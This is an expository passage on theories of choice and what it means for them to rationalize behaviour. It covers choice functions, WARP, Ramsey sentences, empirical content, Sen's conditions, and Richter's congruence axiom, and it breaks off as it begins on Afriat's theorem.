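# Theories of choice and what it means for them to rationalize behaviour

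## What does a theory of choice observe, and what does it posit?

A theory of choice explains why an agent that could do several things does one of them. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have built many such theories. These theories start from what an observer can record, which is what the agent picked and what it could have picked instead. They explain the choice by something no observer can see directly, such as what the agent wants, which considerations it puts first, or what it believes. *Choice and Market Design* (Alva and Doğan, 2021) describes a theory of choice as a set of theoretical entities, such as preferences, priorities and information, together with laws by which those entities produce behaviour. This section calls these the theory's *hidden entities* and its *linking laws*. A theory *rationalizes* the recorded behaviour if some specification of its hidden entities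 would produce that behaviour under its linking laws.

A theory rationalizes behaviour when the record of that behaviour fits the theory. Rationalizing in this sense doesn't mean making excuses, and it has little to do with good sense. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) points out that someone who always chose whatever caused her the greatest pain would count as rational under the usual economic definition.

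People usually care about the part of a theory of choice that can't be observed. An economist who recommends a policy because people would prefer its results is making a claim about their preferences, and much of the evidence for that claim is a record of their choices. How much such a record can support depends on what it contains and what the theorist adds to it.

### The record

An *option* is something an agent can choose, and a *menu* is the set of options available on one occasion. A pair of job offers is a menu in this sense. A *choice function* records what the agent chooses from each menu. For example, an agent might choose tea from {tea, coffee}, tea from {tea, water}, coffee from {coffee, water}, and tea from all three.

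A choice function requires a lot of information. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example of a worker looking for a job, it must specify which job she would choose from every set that employers might offer, not only which she would take if every job in the world were open to her. With three options, there are four menus containing at least two options, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. With four options, there are eleven such menus and 20,736 possible functions.

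A choice function does not refer to wants, reasons or beliefs. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine treating the individual as a robot that receives a description of a menu and outputs one element of that menu. A choice function would completely describe such a robot, or a vending machine.

### What the theorist adds

Rubinstein and Salant say that economic theorists characterize a decision maker with three basic concepts: a collection of objects, mental preferences over those objects, and choice. The objects are things as the decision maker perceives them, so a red triangle may be a triangle to one person and a red thing to another. Mental preferences are attitudes towards the objects, and can concern things the person will never have to choose between. For example, someone can prefer spring to autumn, or have views on what they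 would do as emperor of Rome. Choice is what the choice function records. Mental preferences and choice can therefore each be defined without the other.

Osborne and Rubinstein use a questionnaire to define preference without referring to choice. For every pair of options x and y, it asks whether the person prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. A *preference relation* is a set of answers that is complete and transitive. Complete means that the person answers for every pair. Transitive means that if the person finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, they also find x at least as good as z. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and tea to water has a preference relation. If they preferred water to tea instead, their answers would not be transitive and so would not form a preference relation.

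A *utility function* expresses the same ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for more preferred options and equal numbers for options the agent ranks level. It might assign 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 500, 2 and −17 would do just as well. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with Jill, who writes the alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. Any numbering of the lines that increases up the page is a utility function for Jill. Utility in this sense is an option's position on the page, not a stock of pleasure that she is trying to build up.

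To derive what Jill will do from her list, the theorist also needs a linking law, usually that the agent takes the most preferred option on the menu. This law seems obvious, and *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* notes that one standard text, by Mas-Colell and co-authors, never states it explicitly. In the chapter's own version, agents choose a top-ranked option from those they *believe* to be available, so even the ordinary law involves belief as well as preference.

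The law matters because the same ranking yields different behaviour under different laws. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) discusses people who order the second-cheapest wine on the list. Suppose the bottles cost $20, $30 and $40, and two customers both rank them by price. The first takes the cheapest and drinks the $20 bottle, while the second takes the second-cheapest and drinks the $30 bottle. If the restaurant runs out of the $20 wine, the second customer switches to the $40 bottle, even though the $30 bottle is still available.

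Rubinstein and Salant give a more extreme case. Suppose we could measure a person's happiness, and that because of a mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, he always chooses the option that scores lowest. His preferences are clear and his choices are perfectly regular. A theorist who applied the usual linking law to those choices would infer the reverse of his true ranking, and could not detect the error from the choices alone.

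What the standard approach does, then, is to join the three concepts by assumption. In Rubinstein and Salant's statement of it, the decision maker identifies the options objectively, his choices are consistent with maximizing some preference relation, and that relation is the same as his mental preferences. The second assumption is one that a choice function can contradict. The third is not, and they can find no a priori reason to believe it. (Some economists would reply that there is no need for mental preferences at all, which is a separate dispute.)

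### Two dinners

The best-known test of a choice function is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, or WARP. It requires that an agent who chooses x when y is available never choose y from another menu that contains both. Someone who takes tea from {tea, coffee} and coffee from {tea, coffee, water} violates WARP. Despite its name, the axiom mentions only menus and choices, so one can check it without any view about the agent's mind.

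The classic example of an ordinary person breaking it is a story from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book, which Osborne and Rubinstein quote. A man enters a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, and the waiter offers him broiled salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00. In a first-rate restaurant he would have ordered steak, but he doesn't know this one, so he orders salmon. The waiter then returns from the kitchen and apologizes for not telling him about the fried snails and frogs' legs, at $4.50 each. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak.

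Drop the snails, write out what the man would take on the two remaining pairs of dishes, and the story becomes a complete choice function, the *dinner data*:

| Menu | Chosen | Passed over |
|---|---|---|
| salmon, steak | salmon | steak |
| steak, frogs' legs | steak | frogs' legs |
| salmon, frogs' legs | salmon | frogs' legs |
| salmon, steak, frogs' legs | steak | salmon, frogs' legs |

Two rows together breach WARP if the dish chosen in each is passed over in the other. This happens with salmon and steak in the first and last rows. It happens with no other pair of dishes, because the diner never chooses frogs' legs.

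A second diner chooses differently on the last two menus. Call this record the *cycle data*:

| Menu | Chosen | Passed over |
|---|---|---|
| salmon, steak | salmon | steak |
| steak, frogs' legs | steak | frogs' legs |
| salmon, frogs' legs | frogs' legs | salmon |
| salmon, steak, frogs' legs | salmon | steak, frogs' legs |

The third and last rows together violate WARP, because the diner chooses frogs' legs over salmon in the third and salmon over frogs' legs in the last. The first three rows form a cycle, with salmon chosen over steak, steak over frogs' legs, and frogs' legs over salmon. They don't violate WARP on their own, because no two of their menus share more than one dish. Adding the full menu creates a violation whatever the diner chooses from it, since each dish was rejected for another in one of the first three rows.

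Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we cannot tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. The dinner data break WARP, but on his view that is not enough to call both diners inconsistent, because whether the man in the restaurant has contradicted himself depends on what he was trying to do.

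Theorists of different persuasions would begin on the dinner data in different places:

- A preference theorist posits a ranking of the dishes, and looks for one that puts the diner's pick at the top of every menu.
- A theorist of priorities posits several criteria (standards for comparing dishes, such as price or taste) and looks for an order of applying them that leads to each pick.
- A theorist of information posits beliefs about the kitchen, and asks what the diner could have learned from the menu itself.

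### What counts as an observation

The two tables look like raw data, but whoever draws up such a table has already made several modelling decisions.

The observer counts steak as the same option wherever it appears, which Osborne and Rubinstein identify as an assumption behind the concept of a choice function. This is easy to get wrong, because the agent may not divide up the world as the observer does. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and picks A. The observer records a preference for candidate A, but the person never read the files and likes to take whatever is on top of the pile.

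The opposite mistake is also possible, when people treat as different two things that the observer thinks are the same. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online questionnaire in which people compared nine holiday packages, pair by pair. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris, with the hotel, food and price listed in a different order. Almost everyone rated those two as equally desirable, but a quarter of the participants gave intransitive answers when comparing them with a third, slightly different Paris weekend. Of about 1,300 responses to the whole questionnaire, only 15% contained no intransitivity. These are stated preferences rather than choices, so they do not show anyone behaving like the second diner, but they suggest that cycles are not unusual.

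The observer must also decide whether a choice is one option or several. A *choice correspondence* is a record that may list more than one option per menu. Alva and Doğan give two common readings of such a list. The agent may be indifferent among the listed options, or the list may be a shortlist from which a later stage of the procedure will select. A diner whose entry reads "salmon, steak" might be happy with either, or might have narrowed the menu to two and be about to ask the waiter which to order. Even when the agent would accept several options, an experimenter often sees just one pick. *Preference Identification* (2018) and *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) both allow for this by requiring only that each observed pick be among the agent's best options, without assuming that the agent would have refused the rest.

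The range of menus observed can also decide whether choices pass a test such as WARP. Each table covers every menu with two or more of the dishes, but a real diner sees only one menu in an evening, and a shopper sees only the menus that prices and income allow. Without the last row, the cycle data satisfy WARP, even though the remaining choices still form a cycle.

Finally, the tables treat each choice as certain, so a diner facing a given menu always takes the salmon. Researchers seldom find choices this consistent, and Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) observe that empirical and experimental studies almost always interpret individual choice as probabilistic. The observation is then a frequency, and the theory needs a linking law that yields frequencies. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* contains one such law, under which a subject who prefers one of two options may choose the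 other by mistake.

Frequencies may also come from a group of people, in which case they don't directly show any individual's choice function. Osborne and Rubinstein asked about 1,300 people to choose between two cameras; 48% chose A and 52% chose B. When the menu also included camera C, which was worse than B in both rating and resolution, 30% chose A, 68% chose B and 2% chose C. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% of them must have chosen A from the first menu and B from the second, which violates WARP.

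When the same recorded situation leads to different choices, the variation need not be random. Alva and Doğan suggest that the description of the situation may be incomplete, because it omits some condition in the environment or something about the agent's internal state. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of options that arrive as a list, as products do on a shopping site. A shopper who always buys the first item that is good enough can buy different things when the same products are listed in a different order. If the observer records only the set of products and the purchase, she will seem to be choosing at random.

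## What does it mean to say that a theory rationalizes behaviour?

An observer first decides what counts as an option and records the agent's choices. A theory rationalizes those choices if there exist hidden entities, of the kind the theory posits, that yield them under its linking laws. Suppose an agent chooses tea whenever it is on the menu, and coffee from {coffee, water}. The theory of preference maximization rationalizes her behaviour, because she would make these choices if she ranked tea above coffee and coffee above water, and always took the most preferred option on the menu.

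To show that a theory rationalizes an agent's behaviour, the theorist only has to find a ranking that fits the agent's choices. The ranking need not be the agent's own, and the agent need not have one at all, so the theory would also rationalize a vending machine with the same outputs. *General revealed preference theory* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2017) calls this the "as if" formulation of a theory, because the agent chooses as if she had the ranking.

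One theory can rationalize behaviour that another cannot. The customer who orders the second-cheapest wine switches from the $30 bottle to the $40 bottle when the $20 wine runs out. Preference maximization does not rationalize his orders, because no ranking puts the $30 bottle both above and below the $40 bottle, but a theory whose linking law is "take the second-cheapest" does.

### Exact and weak rationalization

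A linking law can allow more than one choice from a menu. If an agent ranks tea and coffee equally, the law that she takes a most preferred option allows either. A definition of rationalization must therefore specify how closely the predicted and recorded choices have to agree. Under *exact rationalization*, the theory predicts exactly the options that the observer records from each menu. Under *weak rationalization*, the recorded options only have to be among the predicted ones. Suppose the observer records only tea from {tea, coffee}. A ranking with tea above coffee rationalizes this exactly, while a ranking with the two equal rationalizes it only weakly.

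The appropriate form of rationalization depends on how much the observer sees. *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2014) describes two traditions. Abstract work following Richter (1966) assumes that the observer sees everything the agent would be willing to choose from a menu, so it is fair to require the theory to match those choices exactly. Empirical work on shopping following Afriat (1967) assumes that the observer sees one choice, although the agent might have been just as happy with another.

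Weak rationalization can be too easy to achieve. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* points out that complete indifference weakly rationalizes any behaviour. A diner who is indifferent among salmon, steak and frogs' legs could order any of them from any menu, so indifference weakly rationalizes both the dinner data and the cycle data.

Theorists who use the weak form therefore restrict the preferences they will consider. One way is to allow only rankings without ties. Each menu then has a single predicted choice, and when the observer also records a single choice, the exact and weak forms coincide. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* adopts a less restrictive condition called "local strictness", which requires that whenever x is at least as good as y, some option very close to x is strictly better than some option very close to y. This permits some ties but excludes indifference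 among all options.

### The trouble with "there exists"

The definition of rationalizing begins with "there exists", which seems to make a theory hard to test. Chambers and colleagues explain why with Popper's example of swans. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans refutes the claim that a black swan exists, because the next one found may be black. The claim that some utility function fits an agent's choices seems impossible to refute for the same reason, since a theorist could try a thousand utility functions without success and infinitely many would remain.

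Boland argued in 1981 that the theory of rational choice is unfalsifiable for this reason. The argument overlooks that reasoning about a person's choices can sometimes rule out every utility function, whereas ruling out a black swan would require searching the world. Suppose a person takes only tea from {tea, coffee} and only coffee from {tea, coffee, water}. An exact rationalization of the first choice requires a utility function that gives tea a higher number than coffee, and an exact rationalization of the second requires one that gives coffee the higher number. No utility function can do both, so the two observations rule out all of them, including those that nobody has thought of.

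Herbert Simon made the general point in 1985, in a passage that Chambers and colleagues quote. A "there exists" makes a theory unfalsifiable when it concerns something observable, but not necessarily when it concerns something theoretical. Mongin (1986) answered Boland along similar lines. If a theory has "for all" consequences about observable things only, then the claim that suitable hidden entities exist has those consequences too, and an observer can check them.

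### Ramsey sentences

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician, was among the first to ask whether a scientific theory could do without its theoretical terms, in an essay called "Theories" that appeared in 1931. The device that now bears his name works as follows. Write the whole theory as one sentence. Replace each theoretical term with a variable, and put "there exists" in front of the sentence for each variable. For preference maximization the result is roughly:

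> There is a complete and transitive relation among the options, and the agent always chooses an option that bears this relation to every other option on the menu.

If σ(Q) is a theory and Q is its theoretical term, here "preference", the theory's *Ramsey sentence* is ∃Q σ(Q), which replaces the term with an existentially quantified variable. A theory rationalizes a record if and only if its Ramsey sentence is true of that record.

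A Ramsey sentence drops the name of the hidden entity but not the entity itself, since the sentence still says that a suitable relation exists. Full elimination would need an equivalent statement about menus and choices alone. Simon and Groen asked in 1973 when a theory allows this, and their answer relied on a notion of testability that Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, set out and criticize. Simon and Groen required two things of a theory:

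- It must be *finitely testable*. Some possible state of affairs must conflict with the theory, and whenever one does, some finite part of it must conflict with the theory as well.
- It must be *irrevocably testable*. If a state of affairs fits the theory, every finite part of it must fit too, so that no later observation can rescue a theory that has already failed.

The criticism concerns what Simon and Groen count as a finite part. In their account, an observer who has data on some options knows every relation that holds among them, but real observers often don't. Someone who has watched the diner choose between salmon and steak, and between steak and frogs' legs, may never have seen him choose between salmon and frogs' legs. Chambers and colleagues regard such gaps as normal in economic data, and their definition of a data set allows comparisons to be missing.

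### From hidden relations to observable tests

How often can a theorist turn "there exists a preference" into a test that mentions only choices? *General revealed preference theory* gives a broad answer. Its leading example starts from two relations that an observer can record. Write x R y if the agent has treated x as at least as good as y, and x P y if the agent has treated x as strictly better. The theorist posits two hidden relations, ≽ for "at least as good as" and ≻ for "better than", and lays down five axioms, each of which holds for all options x, y and z:

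1. x ≽ y or y ≽ x.
2. If x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
3. x ≻ y exactly when x ≽ y and not y ≽ x.
4. If x R y, then x ≽ y.
5. If x P y, then x ≻ y.

Under Axioms 1 to 3, one hidden relation is a complete and transitive ranking, and the other is its strict part. Axioms 4 and 5 are the linking laws.

All five axioms are *universal*, meaning they begin with "for all" and contain no "there exists". An observer who could see ≽ and ≻ could refute any of the axioms with a single pair or triple of options. But nobody can see ≽ and ≻, and the theory's claim is that there exist some ≽ and ≻ that satisfy the axioms.

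For this theory economists already had an equivalent test in terms of R and P. It is the strong axiom of revealed preference, which rules out any cycle of observed comparisons that contains a strict one. (Afriat's theorem, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey, gives a similar condition for consumers who maximize a continuous and increasing utility function.)

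Chambers and colleagues prove that preference maximization is an instance of a general result. If a theory posits hidden relations, and would have a universal axiomatization if those relations were observable, then it also has a universal axiomatization that mentions only what is observable. A record has a rationalization if and only if it satisfies this second list of axioms.

The second list consists of every universal statement about observables that follows from the theory. Any record that the theory rationalizes must therefore satisfy all of these statements. The converse, that a record which satisfies them all has a rationalization, is harder to prove. For a finite part of the record, the proof is fairly direct. If some finite part had no rationalization, the theory would imply that this pattern never occurs. That statement would then be on the list, and the record would violate it.

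That leaves records with infinitely many options. Treat each possible hidden fact, such as "tea ≽ coffee", as a statement that is either true or false. The theory's axioms then constrain which statements can be true together. Any finite set of these constraints involves only finitely many options, so some assignment of true and false satisfies it. By the compactness theorem from logic, if every finite set of constraints can be satisfied, then all of them can be satisfied at once. An assignment that satisfies them all gives the hidden relations.

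The theorem applies well beyond a single agent's preferences. Suppose an observer sees which strategies were open to the players in several games, and what they played. By the theorem, the observer can test from the observed play whether some set of preferences would make every play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Chambers and colleagues have to exclude ties in the players' preferences here, because players who are indifferent to everything are in equilibrium whatever they do.

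The theorem shows that a suitable list of axioms exists, but the list may be long, and there may be no known neat way to write it down. Finding a test as compact as the strong axiom is a separate task for each theory.

#### Effective tests

A universal theory can still be impossible to refute in practice. Chambers and colleagues therefore also ask whether an axiomatization is *effective*, meaning that an algorithm can list its axioms one by one. If the data violate an effective theory, checking the axioms in the order they are listed will reveal the violation after finitely many steps. The theorem implies that if a theory has an effective universal axiomatization when its hidden relations are treated as observable, its observable counterpart has one too.

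Their example of a universal theory that isn't effective concerns love. In a love cycle of length k, each of k people loves the next, the last loves the first, and there is no other love among them. A scientist proposes that there are no love cycles whose length belongs to a certain set C, so any such cycle would refute the theory. But suppose C is the set of code numbers of all programs that never halt, which no algorithm can list. A critic could then find a real love cycle of a forbidden length and have no way to prove that the length was forbidden.

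Effectiveness in this sense guarantees that a critic can demonstrate a violation, but not that a supporter can demonstrate agreement, which might mean checking an infinite list of axioms. Theories with finitely many axioms, such as preference maximization in the version above, are better off. Given a finite record, one can go through every possible hidden relation among the options in it and see whether any satisfies the axioms. Three options have infinitely many utility functions but only 13 rankings, counting those with ties. Ten options have about 102 million rankings, which is a long check but a finite one. (The definition of "effective" puts no limit on computing time.)

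#### Where the result fails

The theorem does not extend to every theory with something hidden. One exception is the theory that all the men and women in the universe can be paired off, one woman to each man, with nobody left over. The observer can tell who is a man and who is a woman, but cannot see the pairing. If both groups are finite, the theory holds exactly when they are equal in number. If both are infinite, they may still differ in size, as the whole numbers and the points on a line do, and then no complete pairing exists. No finite set of observations could reveal this difference, because any finite sample is compatible with infinite groups of the same size. Chambers and colleagues show that no list of axioms about who is a man and who is a woman, universal or otherwise, captures the theory.

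The theorem allows a "there exists" in front of the hidden relations, but not inside the axioms that govern them. This theory has an axiom of that kind: for each man *there exists* a woman who is his partner. The axiom would be needed even if the pairing were visible. Preference maximization has no such axiom, because completeness and transitivity never require a further option to exist.

### Empirical content

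Choice data may be able to refute a theory without being able to test all of its claims. The 2010 paper gives a way to separate the testable claims from the rest. A theory can be treated as a set of possible agents, each with a full pattern of comparisons among all options. Preference maximization includes every agent whose comparisons are complete and transitive. Utility maximization includes only those whose comparisons some numerical function represents. A finite data set falsifies a theory if no agent in the theory could have produced it. The *falsifiable closure* of a theory is the set of all agents, inside or outside the theory, who would never produce a finite data set that falsifies it.

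Chambers and colleagues identify a theory's empirical content with its falsifiable closure, which is the theory weakened just enough to remove its untestable claims. The published version, *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2014), calls it the least restrictive theory that is observationally equivalent to the original. *Revealed Preference and Model Theory* (Chambers and Echenique, 2016) equivalently describes it as the set of all the theory's falsifiable predictions.

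Utility maximization is more restrictive than preference maximization, because some complete and transitive rankings have no utility function. The standard example is a lexicographic ranking. Someone with such a ranking might always prefer the bundle with more wine, however little bread comes with it, and consider bread only when the amounts of wine are equal. Both goods can come in any quantity. For each quantity of wine, a utility function would have to give a higher number to that wine with one loaf than to the same wine with no bread, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different quantities of wine cannot overlap, because the person always prefers more wine, so each gap contains a different fraction. There would then have to be at least as many fractions as quantities of wine. But the quantities of wine are too numerous to arrange in a numbered list, as one can do with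 the fractions, so no utility function represents this ranking.

No finite record of choices could show that this person lacks a utility function. The record would contain finitely many bundles, so an observer could rank them from worst to best and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Those numbers would be a utility function for the observed bundles. The two theories therefore have the same empirical content, and the additional claim that a utility function exists is untestable.

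What counts as untestable depends on what the observer can record. In this framework, not observing a preference for x over y differs from observing that there is no such preference. Suppose observers can record that the agent finds x at least as good as y, but never that she does not. Then preference maximization has no empirical content, because an agent who is indifferent among all options fits any data they record. Popper's "all swans are white" would also be untestable if nobody could ever establish that a swan was not white.

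A universal theory is therefore not always fully testable. Chambers and colleagues prove that a theory is identical to its empirical content if and only if one can axiomatize it with statements of the form "these observations never occur together". Transitivity qualifies if observers can record the absence of a preference, because it rules out observing together that x is at least as good as y, that y is at least as good as z, and that x is *not* at least as good as z.

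An untestable claim can still contribute to testable predictions when combined with other claims. This example is adapted from the 2010 paper. Suppose one theory is that everyone in a village belongs to the club, and another is that no club member owns a dog. Observers can establish that someone belongs to the club or owns a dog, but never that someone doesn't belong. No observation can then refute the first theory by itself. But together the theories imply that nobody in the village owns a dog, so one dog owner in the village would refute the pair, even if nobody knew whether he was a member. Similarly, combining an untestable assumption about preferences with a second hypothesis may give predictions that neither gives alone.

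When an assumption adds no predictions, though, a theory's fit to the data is no evidence for that assumption. Paul Samuelson used this point against Milton Friedman, who had argued in 1953 that the truth of a theory's assumptions does not matter. As Chambers and colleagues reconstruct Samuelson's reply, when a theory claims more than its empirical content, passing a test does not support the extra claims, and economists should prefer the weaker theory without them.

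### Other senses of the word

Several neighbouring fields use "rationalize" differently. In philosophy, the best-known use comes from Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). For Davidson, a reason rationalizes an action when it explains the action by giving the agent's own reason for it. Such a reason combines a favourable attitude with a belief. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes the switch will turn it on. This resembles an economic theory with preferences and beliefs, but Davidson also requires that the man flipped the switch *because* of that desire and belief. Someone can have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. In the economists' sense, the good reason would rationalize the action equally well whether or not the person acted for that reason.

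To rationalize an act can also mean to justify it by showing that it was reasonable or acceptable. The economists' sense does not require this. Wanting to justify their choices can affect what people choose. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) describes a decision maker who gives up his preferred option and makes a donation, because choosing that option would reveal a lack of generosity. Where a range of attitudes to risk is acceptable, he uses that freedom to get as close as he can to the outcome he wants.

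In everyday speech, rationalizing usually means finding an excuse after the event. The psychoanalyst Ernest Jones wrote in 1908 that "the necessity of providing an explanation" governs people's behaviour. Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2008), in *Rationalization*, start from this phrase to model agents who choose only what they can find an excuse for. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, model people who defend their past choices, even those that were mistakes in hindsight, and predict that sunk costs affect these people's later choices. For example, someone who has paid for a dull evening course might keep attending so that the fee still seems well spent. Both models are theories of choice, so an economist can also ask whether they rationalize, in the formal sense, the behaviour of people who make such excuses.

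Game theorists call a strategy *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about what the other players will do, where that belief allows them only strategies that are themselves best responses to some such belief, and so on without end. Bernheim and Pearce introduced the idea separately in 1984. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The matching player can play heads because she expects heads from her opponent. He might play heads because he expects tails from her, she might play tails because she expects tails from him, and he might play tails because he expects heads from her, which is where the chain began. Heads and tails are therefore rationalizable for both players. As with choice functions, the definition requires that something exist, but here it is a belief rather than a preference. The analyst knows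 the players' preferences and asks what they might do, whereas in the study of choice functions the analyst knows what the agent did and asks what the preferences might be.

### How economists came to their sense

The economists' sense assumes very little about the agent's mind, and the history of consumer theory helps to explain why. Hands (2017), in *The road to rationalisation*, describes this history as a series of attempts to make the theory more empirical. From the 1870s, Jevons, Walras and Menger explained demand by utility, which then meant feelings of pleasure and pain that no observer could see. In the 1930s and 1940s, economists kept the idea that consumers maximize utility but reduced utility to a ranking. Samuelson took another route in 1938, with what later became known as revealed preference theory. According to Hands, he originally intended to remove mental states from the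 theory altogether and to start from consistency among choices.

Once economists took choices as the starting point, they could ask whether any ranking would account for a given record of choices. They now say that such a ranking "rationalizes" the choices. The noun "rationality" is not much older in economics than Samuelson's proposal. *The emergence of the conception of rationality in mainstream economics* (2025) dates its earliest use there to work by Samuelson and Lionel Robbins in the 1930s.

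Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference as a broad framework containing several sharply different theories. Hands also finds that economists generally agreed that each new version of consumer theory had more empirical content than the last, but never agreed on what that content was.

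## Which choices can be rationalized by preferences?

If the observer knows what the agent chooses from every finite menu, preference maximization exactly rationalizes the choices if and only if they satisfy WARP. This result goes back to a 1959 paper by Kenneth Arrow. The dinner data and the cycle data each violate WARP, so no ranking of salmon, steak and frogs' legs yields either diner's choices.

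One half of the result is easy to prove. An agent who always chooses the available option that ranks highest in a fixed ranking will choose x when y is available only if x ranks at least as high as y. She will then never choose y over x from another menu.

For the other half, suppose that her choices satisfy WARP and that she takes one option from each menu. Rank x above y if she takes x from {x, y}. This ranking is complete because she chooses from every pair. It is also transitive. Otherwise there would be three options with x above y, y above z, and z above x, and whatever she took from {x, y, z} would violate WARP, as with the cycle data. If she takes x from a larger menu, then for any other option y on that menu, WARP implies that she does not take y from {x, y}. So x ranks above everything else on the menu.

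Preferences can rationalize only a small share of choice functions. Three options have six rankings without ties, so preference maximization exactly rationalizes 6 of the 24 possible choice functions. With four options, it rationalizes 24 of 20,736.

### Conditions alpha and beta

When a record may list several options per menu, it helps to split WARP into two conditions, which Sen labelled alpha and beta:

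- *Alpha*: if the agent chooses x from a menu, she also chooses x from any smaller part of that menu that still contains it.
- *Beta*: if she chooses both x and y from a menu, and the menu then grows, she chooses both of them or neither.

In a variant of Sen's illustration, condition alpha means that the fastest runner in the world must also be the fastest in her country. Condition beta means that if two runners tie for the national record and one holds the world record, the other does too. Dean proves in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* that choices from all menus of a finite set of options can be represented by a utility function if and only if they satisfy both conditions.

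Both diners violate alpha. The man in the restaurant takes steak from the full menu but not from {salmon, steak}, and the second diner takes salmon from the full menu but not from {salmon, frogs' legs}. Neither can violate beta, because each always picks a single dish. Beta matters when a diner would accept more than one dish. Suppose a third diner would accept either salmon or steak from {salmon, steak}, but only salmon when frogs' legs are also available. Her choices can satisfy alpha, but they violate beta, and no ranking can rationalize them because it would have to place salmon both level with steak and above it.

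### Revealing a preference without maximizing it

*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone 2024) divides WARP in another way. It defines the *revealed preference* using only two-option menus, ranking x strictly above y if the agent chooses x alone from {x, y}. WARP guarantees two properties: this relation is complete and transitive, and it accounts for choices from larger menus. Each property can hold without the other.

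In Schenone's first example, a shopper takes an apple over a banana, a kiwi or a date. Between a banana and a kiwi, she would accept either, and she takes both over a date. These choices reveal a consistent ranking, with apples at the top and dates at the bottom. But when all four fruits are on offer, she would accept either an apple or a date.

The second example is a traveller who chooses Amsterdam over Brussels, but would accept either city from {Brussels, Korea} and either from {Amsterdam, Korea}. Her "at least as good as" relation is not transitive, because Brussels is at least as good as Korea and Korea is at least as good as Amsterdam, but Brussels is not at least as good as Amsterdam. Offered all three, she would accept Amsterdam or Korea, the only destinations with nothing strictly above them. The relation therefore rationalizes her choices in a wider sense, although it isn't a preference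 relation.

Schenone gives an axiom for each property:

- *Tau*: if the agent takes x alone from {x, z}, and z is among her choices from {z, y}, then she takes x alone from {x, y}. This holds if and only if the revealed preference is a preference relation.
- *Rho*: she chooses x from a menu containing y exactly when she would choose x from {x, y} and would also choose x from the menu without y. This holds if and only if the revealed preference rationalizes her choices.

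Both diners violate WARP, but tau distinguishes them. The first diner satisfies tau, because his choices from pairs rank salmon above steak and steak above frogs' legs. He violates rho, because he chooses steak from the full menu but salmon when the menu offers only salmon and steak. The second diner violates both tau and rho. Her choices from pairs form a cycle, so every dish on the full menu has another ranked above it, and the revealed preference predicts no choice from that menu.

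This is useful to anyone who wants to repair the theory. For the first diner, one could keep the ranking from pairs and look for something on the larger menu that changes it. Schenone suggests that the frogs' legs act as a reference point that changes how the other dishes compare. But the ranking from pairs may not be his real taste. In the story he prefers steak if the kitchen is good, so the full menu may be a better guide to what he likes than the menus of two. The second diner has no ranking from pairs to keep.

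### When the observer sees fewer menus

Dean points out that a set of 20 options has more than a million subsets, so no experimenter will see choices from all of them. WARP is then no longer enough. The first three rows of the cycle data (salmon over steak, steak over frogs' legs, frogs' legs over salmon) satisfy WARP, alpha and beta, yet no ranking yields all three choices. In the proof for complete records, it was the choice from {x, y, z} that exposed such a cycle. The proof needs only the menus of two and three options to build the ranking, so WARP still suffices for any record that covers all of those. (Alva and Doğan call such a collection of menus *connected*.)

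When the record has other gaps, the observer has to follow chains of choices. An option x is *directly revealed preferred* to y if the agent chooses x from a menu that contains y, and *revealed preferred* to y if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. The *strong axiom of revealed preference*, which Hendrik Houthakker introduced for consumers in 1950, requires that if x is revealed preferred to a different option y, the agent never chooses y from a menu that contains x. If she chooses one option per menu, a ranking without ties can rationalize her choices if and only if they satisfy the strong axiom, whichever menus the observer has seen. The three choices above violate it because a chain leads from salmon through steak to frogs' legs, but the diner chooses frogs' legs when she could have had salmon.

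The corresponding condition for records with ties is Richter's *congruence axiom*. If a chain leads from x to y, and the agent chooses y from a menu that contains x, then she must also choose x from that menu. Suppose someone would accept tea or coffee from {tea, coffee}, and coffee or cocoa from {coffee, cocoa}, but only tea from {tea, cocoa}. A chain leads from cocoa through coffee to tea, so congruence requires her to accept cocoa from {tea, cocoa} too. As Nishimura and colleagues state Richter's theorem, choices from any collection of menus can be exactly rationalized by a complete and transitive preference if and only if they satisfy congruence.

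The chains usually leave some options unranked against each other, and the theorist must fill in the rest. Suppose an agent takes salmon from {salmon, steak} and soup from {soup, salad}, and the observer sees nothing else. These choices don't rank the salmon against the soup, and six complete rankings without ties fit them. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that some completion always exists, even with infinitely many options. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, describe how the field came to allow more general collections of menus. Samuelson and Houthakker studied shoppers' budgets, Arrow and Sen studied all finite menus, and Richter and Bengt Hansson allowed any collection of menus.

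### Purchases and Afriat's theorem

A shopper's menu is every bundle of goods she can afford. The observer sees a few of these menus and one purchase from each. Indifference among all bundles would weakly rationalize any such record, so economists also assume that more of any good is better.

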